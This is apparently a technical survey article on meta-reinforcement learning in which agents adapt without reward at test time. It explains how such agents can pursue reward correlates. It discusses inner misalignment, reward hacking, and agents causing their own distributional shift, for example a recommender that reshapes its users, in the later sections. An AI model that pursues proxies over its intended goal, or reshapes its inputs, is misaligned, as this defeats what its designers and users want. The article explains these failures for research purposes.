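# Meta-reinforcement learning without reward at test time, and the risk of learning reward correlates instead of reward

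## Learning to learn from reward, and what changes when reward is missing at test time

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. During training, the agent receives reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. In the most common form, the agent also receives reward on new tasks and uses it to adjust its behaviour. In another form, the agent receives no reward after deployment and has to adapt using whatever else it can observe. This form is useful in practice because measuring reward often requires sensors or human supervisors that are available only in the laboratory. The safety worry is that an agent that adapts without reward must be relying on some other signal, and a signal that closely matched reward in training may stop matching it later.

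Reinforcement learning itself works by trial and error. An agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns the step a number $r$. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another (the dynamics) and the reward function together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, which is the field's formal notion of a task. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of $T$ steps from a starting state, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected return,

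$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, observed that the best Atari-playing agents of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master a game, against two hours for a human player. They put the gap down to prior knowledge, which the human has and the agent must rebuild from nothing.

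### The outer loop and the inner loop

Meta-RL tries to supply that prior knowledge through training. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function $f$ that maps data from a task to a policy. People ordinarily design $f$, but in meta-RL a slow training process, called the outer loop, learns it. The learned $f$ is called the inner loop, and it adapts quickly within a single task.

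During meta-training the outer loop draws a task $\mathcal{M}$ from a distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$, lets the inner loop work on it for a trial of $H$ episodes, adds up the returns, and changes the parameters $\theta$ of $f$ so that later trials go better. If $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the data from the trial so far, the adapted policy has parameters $\phi=f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$, and the outer objective is

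$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\Big[\,\sum_{h=K}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[G(\tau_h)\big]\Big],$$

where $\tau_h$ is episode $h$ of the trial, counting from 0, and $G(\tau_h)$ is its discounted return. The outer average runs over tasks drawn from $p(\mathcal{M})$, the inner one over the episodes that the adapted policies produce in a given task. In words: the expected return, over the whole range of tasks, of the policies that the inner loop produces. The index $K$ marks the episode at which scoring starts. With $K=0$ the agent has to earn reward while it is still finding out what the task is; a larger $K$ gives it some free episodes to explore first, and so makes risky exploration cheaper.

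Beck and colleagues illustrate this with tasks whose goals lie at different points on a circle around the agent's starting position. Standard reinforcement learning from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of steps to solve one of these tasks. A meta-trained agent has learned that goals lie on the circle, so it searches the circumference and needs only a handful of episodes. At meta-test, the phase after training, $\theta$ stays fixed and only the inner loop runs.

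### A network with a memory, and a gradient step

Two designs of the inner loop have become standard. In RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, the policy is a recurrent neural network, whose internal activations (its hidden state) carry information from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward for that action, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. A trial is a series of episodes on one task. The hidden state carries over between these episodes and resets when a new task begins. The weights do not change within a trial, so all the adaptation happens in the hidden state. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximises reward over the whole trial, and nobody has to program exploration separately. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that this objective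 encourages early exploration, because an agent that quickly identifies its task collects more reward in the remaining episodes.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on multi-armed bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among arms that pay out with unknown probabilities. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a classical solution designed by hand. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins approximation earned 463.7. The same network closed that gap when the researchers trained it to copy the Gittins choices, which suggests that it had enough capacity and that the outer loop's optimiser had limited its performance.

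Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, keeps a conventional learning rule in the inner loop and learns only where it should start. The agent collects a batch of data $\mathcal{D}_0$ with its initial parameters $\phi_0$ and takes a gradient step towards higher return:

$$\phi_1=\phi_0+\alpha\sum_{\mathcal{D}_0}A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_{\phi_0}\log\pi_{\phi_0}(a_t|s_t).$$

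Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $A$ is the advantage, an estimate from the rewards of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. The step makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The adapted policy then collects a second batch, $\mathcal{D}_1$, and the outer loop moves $\phi_0$ in the direction that would have raised the return on that batch. After training on many tasks, one or a few steps from $\phi_0$ improve the policy substantially.

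Beck and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that has to learn which objects are hot. With a gradient-based inner loop, the robot may touch the stove several times before it has a usable estimate, while with a recurrent one it can learn never to touch a hot surface more than once. But a recurrent inner loop trained on a narrow range of tasks often generalises badly beyond them. MAML can still adapt in such cases, because a gradient step on real reward tends to improve the policy even in a task unlike any in training, provided there is enough data.

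### Taking reward out of the inner loop

When the agent will receive no reward at meta-test, the usual response is to withhold reward from the inner loop during meta-training too, so that the agent practises under the conditions it will later face. The outer loop still uses reward. In MAML, $\mathcal{D}_0$ then contains only states and actions, while the rewards that go with $\mathcal{D}_1$ still drive the outer update. Jan Leike describes the same arrangement for RL² in his essay *What is inner alignment?* and calls it "rewardless meta-RL". The agent gets observations throughout the trial, and at the end the training process computes the sum of discounted rewards and uses it to update the network.

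Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef. The manufacturer fits several laboratory kitchens with expensive sensors that detect scratched counters, water damage or broken furniture, and builds the reward function from their readings. Fitting the same sensors in every customer's home would cost too much, so the robot must learn a new kitchen's layout and appliances without reward. They offer the chef as an aspiration, while existing robotics work deals with narrower problems of manipulation and walking.

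In the customer's kitchen, the robot no longer receives the reward signal, the number delivered to the agent. The reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, still applies. A scratched counter is just as bad there as in the laboratory, and an observer with the right instruments could still work out the robot's score. The outer loop used the reward function during training, and the effects persist in the robot's weights. But the outer loop has stopped, so a low score in the new kitchen changes nothing in the robot.

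Monitored Markov decision processes formalize the same distinction. The environment generates a reward at every step, and a separate monitor either shows the agent the true value or replaces it with a symbol for "unobserved". Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves the room. The task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives a small example in which pressing a button turns monitoring on but penalizes the agent. The best policy is to not press the button and walk to the rewarding cell, since the reward there counts even if the agent doesn't see it.

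In such a world, an agent without prior experience is at a disadvantage. Kazemipour and colleagues note that if it can never observe the reward for an action, it can never learn that the action was best. Their solution is a pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst about outcomes it can never observe. If one path leads to gold and a second leads to such an outcome, it takes the gold, even if the second path leads to something better. A meta-trained agent can be less cautious because reward shaped its behaviour during training. If similar paths usually led to high reward in the training tasks, it may take the second path without ever seeing a reward. Whether that is an improvement depends on how closely the new task resembles the training tasks.

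How much the agent's performance drops without its reward input depends on what other inputs it has. In the ten-armed bandit, the network would see only its own choices, so it could not tell the arms apart, and no strategy could achieve an average reward of more than 50 over 100 pulls. The drop would probably be far smaller in a maze experiment from the same paper, where the reward comes mainly from reaching a red block that the network can see. A network trained on many such mazes could plausibly learn to head for the red block with no reward input. MAML has a more basic difficulty, because its inner step multiplies by an advantage $A$ computed from rewards and so can't be taken without them. Any reward-free version needs a substitute for $A$, such as the learned one that Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019) proposed in *NoRML*.

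A learned substitute for reward lets MAML take a gradient step at test time, but it doesn't restore MAML's ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks, which came from being corrected by the task's real reward. With the substitute, the direction of the step depends on what was learned in meta-training, so a gradient-based agent is vulnerable to unfamiliar tasks much as a recurrent agent is.

Reward can be present or absent in either phase, and the literature has a name for most of the combinations.

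| Setting | Reward in meta-training | Reward at meta-test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard meta-RL | Yes, in both loops | Yes |
| Unsupervised meta-RL | No task reward | Yes |
| Sparse reward at test | Yes, dense if available | Yes, but mostly zeros |
| No reward at test | Yes, in the outer loop only | No |

Unsupervised meta-RL is the reverse of the case at issue here. In the kitchen example, the manufacturer does not know what its customers will want, so it trains the robot without their reward functions and each customer supplies one later. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) handles this by having the training process generate its own varied reward functions, on the assumption that only the reward will differ and the dynamics will stay the same. Sparse reward also differs from having no reward. An agent with sparse reward receives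 a number at every step and can learn from a zero that it has not reached the goal, while an agent without a reward signal does not get this information. Zero-shot reinforcement learning falls outside the table because the user supplies the objective at test time. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is typically done: the user provides a large set of experience labelled with rewards, and the agent infers from it what to maximise.

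### Two versions of the reward-free setting

Meta-RL agents normally receive reward as an input because they do not know which task they face, including its reward function. Grigsby and colleagues write a task as a pair of hidden parameters, one for the dynamics and one for the reward function. Reward is ordinarily the evidence about the reward function, so whether an agent can do without it depends on which parameter varies across tasks.

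In the setting that Beck and colleagues describe, only the dynamics vary, and the method assumes that the agent can identify its task without reward. Ada and Ugur (2025), in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, study problems of this type. In one, an agent must reach a goal while an unknown force field pushes it off course. In another, it must balance a pole on a cart using an angle sensor with an unknown bias. The agent can infer the force or the bias from how states follow its actions, and it needs only one attempt at the new task to adapt, where earlier work used 25. It does not have to infer what counts as success, because that was the same in every training task. If the agent in the circle example had to find the goal without reward, and nothing visible marked it, the method could not work, because every point on the circle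 would produce the same observations.

Leike's examples require more of the agent. In the simplest, a bandit's arms return a vector of observations $o$ instead of a payout, and a fixed function $f$ that the agent never sees turns each vector into a reward, $r=f(o)$. Strictly speaking, the reward function is constant here too. But the agent has to judge which outcome is worth having using only its learned approximation of $f$, and at test time the vectors may lie outside the range on which it learned that approximation.

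In another of his examples, the goal itself changes from task to task. A language model trains on a succession of board games, each with its rules written in ordinary language, and plays a few rounds of each against a fixed opponent. Each game has a different winning condition, which the model has to work out from the text. Similarly, when a user gives a language model a few worked examples to continue, the model has to infer the task from them. The agent can adapt without reward in these cases because its observations describe the goal, or at least contain some evidence of it, but it must interpret them correctly.

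Mistakes about dynamics and mistakes about goals have different consequences. A chef who misjudges an unfamiliar oven burns the dinner, which looks like incompetence. A model that misreads the rules of an unfamiliar game can still play skilfully and plan ahead, but pursue the wrong goal. This is an instance of what Leike calls inner misalignment, a mismatch at test time between the reward function implicit in the agent's behaviour and the one its designers wanted.

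## Reward correlates: how an agent can pursue a reward it never sees

Beck and colleagues write that an inner loop that receives no reward "may learn to maximize reward by maximizing its correlates". They do not derive this claim, but it follows from the account of optimal exploration elsewhere in their survey if rewards are removed from the agent's observations.

### Expected reward under a belief

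Let $h_t=(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t)$ be the states and actions that the agent has seen in the current task, without any rewards. The agent's belief $b_t(\mathcal{M})$ is the probability, given this history, that it faces task $\mathcal{M}$. By Bayes' rule,

$$b_t(\mathcal{M})\;\propto\;p(\mathcal{M})\,P^{\mathcal{M}}_0(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}P^{\mathcal{M}}(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k).$$

The factor $p(\mathcal{M})$ reflects how often the task came up in training, and the other factors reflect how well its starting states and dynamics account for what the agent has seen. The probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel because the agent chooses them from the history alone.

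This formula does not include the reward function, so no amount of exploration would reveal which point on the circle held an unmarked goal. An agent can use its history to tell tasks with different rewards apart only if they also differ in something it can observe, such as a written rule or a coloured marker.

Acting well under this uncertainty means maximising the expected reward given the belief, which Beck and colleagues write as

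$$R^{+}(s_t,b_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim b_t}\big[R_{\mathcal{M}}(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Their belief draws on past rewards as well, but the formula keeps its form without them. The link to training is the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{\mathcal{M}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R^{+}(s_t,b_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The left side is what the outer loop measures, ignoring discounting. The right side computes the same average in two stages, first over the tasks compatible with each history and then over the histories. The outer loop therefore uses the true reward but trains the inner loop to make the choices that maximise $R^{+}$, which depends only on what the agent observes. A perfectly trained agent behaves as if $R^{+}$ were its reward, whether or not the network computes $R^{+}$.

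A reward correlate is a signal other than reward that accompanied reward on the training tasks and can guide adaptation in its place. In the terms above, it is an observation that shifts $R^{+}$. In the ten-armed bandit, an agent without reward averages at most 50 points over 100 pulls. Suppose that a lamp marks the best arm in every bandit. If the arms' payout probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of ten pays out with probability 10/11 on average, so an agent that always pulls the lit arm earns about 91 points. The network that Duan and colleagues trained, which could see its rewards, earned 83.5 because it had to use some pulls to find a good arm.

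### What the history has to reveal

A less reliable lamp limits performance. Suppose it lights the best arm in 60% of bandits and one of the other nine at random in the rest. Following the lamp is still the best policy, and earns about 73 points. Neither more training nor more pulls can raise that score, because the agent never becomes more than 60% sure which arm is best.

For a single choice after a history $h$, the general relation is

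$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathcal{M}}(a)\mid h\big]\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\Big[\max_a R_{\mathcal{M}}(a)\Big].$$

The left side is the most that a reward-free agent can earn, and the right side is the most it could earn if it knew the task. The two are equal when, for every history that occurs, the same action is best in every task that the history leaves possible. The agent therefore does not have to identify its task completely. Beck and colleagues make the same point with a navigation problem containing a goal and an irrelevant object. Only the goal's position changes the best route, so the agent can ignore the object. In longer tasks, the agent may have to use steps to gather the evidence, which further reduces the most it can earn.

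Partial monitoring, an older branch of learning theory, has an exact condition of this kind. In each round the learner chooses an action $a$, the environment independently produces an outcome $o$, and the learner sees a feedback symbol $\Phi_{ao}$ while its loss $L_{ao}$ stays hidden. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, call a game globally observable if for every pair of actions $a$ and $b$ there is a function $v_{ab}$ of the feedback such that

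$$L_{ao}-L_{bo}=\sum_c v_{ab}(c,\Phi_{co})\quad\text{for every outcome }o.$$

The learner must be able to reconstruct differences in loss from the feedback its actions produce, but it doesn't need to know the losses themselves.

One example is a service that runs a cheap, weak language model beside an expensive, strong one. Querying the strong model incurs a loss of 1. Serving the weak model's answer incurs no loss if the strong model would have agreed, and a loss greater than 1 if it would not. The service learns whether the two agree only when it queries the strong model, but occasional queries let it estimate how often the weak answer is wrong and so which option has the lower average loss. If the service never compared the two answers, agreement and disagreement would produce identical feedback, so no function of that feedback could equal a loss difference that is negative in one case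 and positive in the other. Researchers call such games hopeless, because the learner's excess loss over the best policy may grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. In globally observable games, it need not grow faster than $T^{2/3}$.

Prior knowledge can make up for missing feedback. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes a game with two actions and a feedback symbol that never varies. If the learner knows that the first action always gives a reward of 1 and the second 0, it can choose correctly from the first round. If the first action's reward could be either 1 or negative, the feedback can't distinguish the two cases, and any learner does badly in at least one of them. A meta-trained agent resembles the learner that knows the rewards, as long as its tasks stay within the range it trained on.

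As Kirschner and colleagues explain, a learner in partial monitoring starts with a description of how feedback and reward are related. A reward-free agent lacks this advantage and has to learn the relation from the outer loop. Informative observations are therefore not enough for the agent, because the relation between observation and reward that it learned in training must also hold at meta-test.

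How much the outer loop contributes here becomes clearer from a setting that does without it. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, study a learner that never receives reward, even in training, and has no description of the feedback either. It sees a context, acts, and receives a feedback vector $y$ that carries information about a hidden reward $r$ of 0 or 1. It then searches jointly for a policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$, which turns the feedback into an estimated reward. The search maximises the gap in decoded reward between $\pi$ and a policy that acts at random. If the feedback depends on the reward alone, this gap equals

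$$\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{random}})\big)\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=1]-\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=0]\big),$$

where $V$ is the true expected reward. The product is positive when both factors are positive, and also when both are negative, which happens when a bad policy meets a decoder that reads every signal backwards. With ten actions of which one is right, the best policy with a perfect decoder scores 0.9, and the worst policy with a perfectly inverted decoder scores 0.1, so the learner can find the correct reading. With two actions both combinations score 0.5, and no quantity of data separates success from failure. In meta-RL the outer loop's reward removes this ambiguity, though only for observations of the sort that appear in training.

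### Kinds of correlate

Correlates differ in their causal connection to reward, and this affects what happens when an agent acts to obtain more of them.

A feature may accompany reward only because of how the training tasks were built. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on mazes where it was rewarded for reaching a yellow gem, then tested it in mazes that held a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went to the star. The color yellow had no effect on the reward, but it had always been present when the agent was rewarded in training. In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike calls this the best empirical demonstration of inner alignment problems he has seen.

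A reward correlate can be a precondition for success, in which case it helps bring about the reward. Beck and colleagues point out that a robot chef must find ingredients before it can cook, and that it has an incentive to look for them only if this leads to a cooked meal. After the outer loop has rewarded enough meals, a worktop full of ingredients is a good sign that a trial is going well. It would be a bad guide if a customer wanted last night's dinner reheated, because the robot wouldn't need to gather ingredients.

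Other correlates are side effects of success. Xie and colleagues suggest that a smart speaker could learn to give useful answers from a user's idiosyncratic signs of pleasure or annoyance. But an answer can produce the sign without being useful, as when a user laughs because the answer is absurd. Xie and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that feedback depends only on the reward, whereas here the action affects the feedback directly. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the feedback depend on the action too, as long as it does not depend on the context once the action and reward are known.

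The behaviour of another agent can also stand in for reward. Some of the imitation methods that Beck and colleagues survey give a robot's inner loop only the sequence of states visited by an expert, who is sometimes human. These states are informative because the expert knows the goal. But an agent that has learned to follow experts may follow a misguided one just as readily.

Instructions are the most direct evidence, but they work only if the agent interprets them correctly. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a teacher knows the reward function and a learner does not. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, and the learner holds a belief about the weights. When the teacher says "Good job", the learner detects positive sentiment, connects it with the features of what it just did, and raises its estimate of their weights, so praise given only out of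 politeness would mislead it.

Finally, the agent may rely on its own learned estimates of how good an action is. Examples are NoRML's learned advantage and a learned critic, which estimates an action's return from the state and the data so far. These estimates summarise the other correlates and have no independent access to the reward. If yellow went with reward in training, a critic may have learned to rate yellow things highly, so the agent can't use it to check whether yellow things are actually rewarded.

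An agent may treat any of these signals as evidence or as a target. An agent that uses the lamp in the bandit as evidence about the arms would gain nothing by moving the lamp to another arm, but one that has learned to seek the light might well move it. The two agents behave identically in training as long as nobody can move the lamp.

### Inner misalignment in a two-armed bandit

Such a difference can appear as what Leike calls inner misalignment, a mismatch at test time between an agent's implicit reward function and the desired one. He uses "implicit" to mean that the designers may be unable to find or inspect the function in the network.

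Because the comparison applies at test time, a change in the tasks can make an agent misaligned even if its weights stay the same. An agent can also perform badly and still be aligned, like the chef who misjudges an unfamiliar oven. Under this definition, a wrong generalisation is enough to make an agent misaligned, even without deception or a hidden plan.

Leike's bandit, whose arms return observations instead of payouts, makes the failure easy to calculate if each observation has only two numbers. Let each arm return a pair $(x,y)$, let the reward be $x$, and let $y=x$ for every arm in training. Now consider agents that rank the arms by the score

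$$s_w(x,y)=wx+(1-w)y.$$

In training, this score equals $x$ whatever the value of $w$. Agents with different $w$ make the same choices and earn the same returns, so the outer loop's updates cannot favour one over another. An agent's final $w$ depends on its network design and random starting weights.

At test time arm A returns $(0.8,\,0.1)$ and arm B returns $(0.3,\,0.9)$. The score of A is $0.1+0.7w$ and that of B is $0.9-0.6w$.

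| $w$ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Reward per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | A | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.48 | A | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | B | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | B | 0.3 |

The two scores are equal at $w=8/13$, or about 0.62, and every agent with a lower $w$ picks B. Such an agent loses 0.5 reward on each pull and can't detect the loss from anything it observes. An agent with $w=0.5$, for example, rates B at 0.6 and A at 0.45, so B is the better choice by its own scoring.

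The agent could notice that $x$ and $y$ differ, which never happened in training, but it still wouldn't know which of the two numbers to trust. Caution does not help either. If the agent treats every $w$ between 0 and 1 as possible and judges each arm by its worst case, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.3, so it still picks B. Nor can the agent rely on its belief over tasks, because the training distribution gave zero probability to arms with $x\neq y$, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief undefined after an observation of zero probability. The argument that a well-trained agent maximises expected reward applies only to the tasks in $p(\mathcal{M})$, which do not include this one.

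An agent that receives the rewards can identify the better arm by pulling each one once. It gets 0.8 from A and 0.3 from B, stays with A, and has 79.5 points after 100 pulls. A reward-free agent with $w$ below 8/13 also tries each arm once, but then stays with B and ends up with 30.5. Random choice would average 55. This comparison assumes that the first agent has learned to follow its reward input when the observations conflict with it. It has little chance to learn this if the observations always agree with the reward during training.

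Within this family of scores, training would have constrained $w$ more tightly if it had included arms that ranked differently by $x$ than by $y$. Leike's remedy is to retrain on the new tasks with a reward function that the designers trust, which works by supplying such cases.

### Shifts that the agent causes itself

In the bandit, the change came from outside, but an agent can also cause one itself. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". A crash predictor trained on summer data undergoes an ordinary distribution shift when it is used on snowy roads. A news recommender that promotes inflammatory articles, and so drives moderate readers away, causes the shift itself. It may also change what the remaining readers want to click on. Either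 effect can make its predictions more accurate without making it any better at predicting what the original readers would click on. The paper stresses that such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision-warning system prevents the crashes it predicts.

Leike uses his board-game example to connect the idea to inner misalignment. If the model's toxic language during play drives some users away, and those who remain prefer different games whose winning conditions the model misreads, then the model has caused its own misalignment.

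Meta-training offers some protection because the outer loop scores the agent on the situations its own behaviour leads to. If pursuing a correlate makes it stop tracking reward within the same trial, the return drops and training discourages the pursuit. This process does not correct for effects that take longer than a trial or carry over from one trial to the next, such as a change in the user base, which does not show up in any single game.

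Two papers on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward function and badly on the true one, formalise how a proxy's reliability depends on behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as $r$-correlated if it has a correlation of $r>0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a given base policy produces. Hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the two-armed bandit, an agent that earns 0.3 per pull likewise does worse than random choice, although there the correlation had already failed when the new arms arrived. Under auto-induced shift, the agent starts where the correlation holds and moves away. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, across all stochastic policies, an increase in the proxy is guaranteed never to lower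 the true return only if the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. However, an agent that stays close to its training behaviour may never reach the point where the two rewards diverge.

Krueger and colleagues also tested whether meta-learning makes an algorithm more likely to exploit shifts it causes itself. In one experiment, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised the current reward by 1/2 and lowered the next one by 1. The inner learner had a discount factor of 0, so it was supposed to consider only the current reward and defect. Without meta-learning, it almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth. Steady cooperation earns 0 per step and steady defection earns −1/2, so learners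 that happened to cooperate did better and the outer loop copied them. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although neither the reward nor the inner learner's discount factor had changed.

A different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over an interval, had a similar effect, but only when the interval was longer than one step. This supports the authors' explanation that an outer loop can introduce an incentive to increase future reward that the inner loop lacks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Q-learning, a standard algorithm with no outer loop, also kept cooperating in three of five runs. The authors attribute this to a correlation between the agent's current move and its previous one.

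The same tendency appeared in a simulated news service. Recommenders trained with the population method became accurate sooner, and they changed both the user base and the users' interests faster. The difference appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. In the simulation, showing a user an article always raised that user's interest in its topic. The experiment therefore tested how much meta-learning speeds up such shifts, not how common they are in real services. Regularly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made, nearly removed the effect in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

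These experiments are good evidence that an outer loop can select for agents that reshape their own inputs, but in all of them the outer loop was still running and still had a performance score. So far, Leike's hypothetical case is the only support for the further claim that such an agent, once deployed without reward, would go on to spoil the correlates it depends on.

### Whether an agent has one implicit reward function

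Leike's definition refers to the agent's implicitly represented reward function as if there were exactly one. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover reward functions from behaviour, gives reason to doubt this. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any policy, provided that actions the policy never takes may also be optimal (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

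*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises the ambiguity exactly for Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose better actions with higher probability according to a standard formula. Two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a combination of potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. Potential shaping adds a term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for each move from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole path the added terms cancel except at the ends, so shaping does not affect which behaviour is best. $S'$-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

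Shaping is not a problem for the definition, because reward functions that differ only by shaping have the same optimal behaviour even after the dynamics change. Redistribution is a problem, because the optimal behaviour can then differ. In one example, a lever opens a red room or a green room with equal probability, and an agent can earn 0.5 by leaving it alone. One reward function gives 1 for either room, and another gives 2 for red and 0 for green. Pulling the lever is better under both, so the agent's behaviour in this building cannot show which function it has. If the lever later opens only the green room, pulling it is still better under the first function but not under the second.

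The two-armed bandit has the same structure, since every $w$ fits the training data. But the definition applies at test time, when the agent's choices help identify $w$. Picking B over A implies that $w$ is below 8/13. If the agent also preferred $(0.4,\,0.6)$ to $(0.6,\,0.45)$, $w$ would have to be below 3/7. An observer could equally suppose that the agent scores arms by $x$ and has a fault that makes it choose the worst one, but can test this by holding $x$ fixed and varying $y$. If the choices follow $y$, the fault doesn't explain them. Koch and Langosco's maze test similarly separated the colour from the object and recorded where the agent went.

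Under a revised definition that avoids the objection, an agent is misaligned on a set of tasks if its behaviour there is consistently good by some simple, non-constant reward function and bad by the desired one. Several such functions may fit, but there is no need to pick one, because under any of them the agent is competently doing the wrong thing. What counts as "simple" is still a matter of judgement. The revised definition also drops Leike's stronger claim that the policy will do well only if it learns a representation of the training-time reward function. When only the dynamics vary between tasks, as when an unknown force pushes the agent off course, a network can learn to push back without scoring any outcomes. Because the definition concerns only behaviour, it does not require a mesa-optimiser, a learned model that itself searches for high-scoring plans.

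In some systems, the stand-in for reward is a separate module whose output engineers can read. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) trains a module that outputs a reward for the inner loop at each step, so it is clear which function guides adaptation. Comparing that function literally with the desired reward would still be misleading, because intrinsic rewards exist partly to encourage exploration, and a useful one can differ greatly from the reward the designers care about. A module that rewarded the robot chef for opening cupboards would not match the customer's wishes, yet the chef might cook exactly the right dinner because it had found everything it needed.

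## Learning rules that adapt a policy without reward

NoRML (No-Reward Meta Learning) replaces the advantage in MAML's inner step with a learned function, so the step does not require reward. Yang and colleagues designed it for settings where only the dynamics vary, as when a robot that has learned to run forward develops a faulty motor.

### How NoRML replaces the advantage

In a new task, the agent first runs its initial policy, with parameters $\phi_0$, for 25 episodes, or rollouts. It records every transition $(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ but no rewards. A small neural network $A_\psi$, with weights $\psi$, turns each transition into a number, and the agent takes a single gradient step:

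$$\phi_1=\phi_0+\phi_{\text{off}}+\alpha\sum_{\mathcal{D}_0}g_t\,A_\psi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $g_t=\nabla_{\phi_0}\log\pi_{\phi_0}(a_t|s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action $a_t$ more probable, as in MAML.

The plus sign before $\alpha$ makes actions with a positive $A_\psi$ more probable, just as MAML does for actions with a positive advantage. Yang and colleagues print a plus in one equation and a minus in their algorithm listing. Either could work, because $\psi$ starts at random and the outer loop could learn a function with the opposite sign. But the learned function they plot is highest for actions that head towards the goal, which fits the plus sign, and Ada and Ugur also use a plus when they restate the method.

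The term $\phi_{\text{off}}$ is a learned offset, the same for every task. A policy that explores well has to try many different actions, while an adapted policy should settle on a few good ones, and one gradient step may be too small to make that change. The offset provides the part of the change that is common to all tasks. It contains no information about the particular task, so everything the agent learns about that task comes through $A_\psi$.

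The outer loop still uses reward. It computes an ordinary advantage from 25 rollouts of the adapted policy and adjusts $\phi_0$, $\phi_{\text{off}}$ and $\psi$ together to raise that policy's return, $J(\phi_1)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\psi$ in a single task is

$$\nabla_\psi J(\phi_1)=\alpha\sum_{\mathcal{D}_0}c_t\,\nabla_\psi A_\psi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\qquad c_t=g_t\cdot\nabla_{\phi_1}J(\phi_1).$$

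The coefficient $c_t$ is positive if making $a_t$ more probable would move the parameters in a direction that raises the return after adaptation. Training then raises $A_\psi$ for such transitions and lowers it where $c_t$ is negative. Training never compares the output of $A_\psi$ with a reward or a real advantage.

Yang and colleagues write that, in a sense, the learned function "is not a true advantage function", and that its values can differ greatly from the estimated advantages. It is whatever function makes the update work on the training tasks. Its scale is arbitrary, since doubling $A_\psi$ and halving $\alpha$ gives the same step. Adding a number that depends only on the state $s_t$ does not change the expected step, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own actions.

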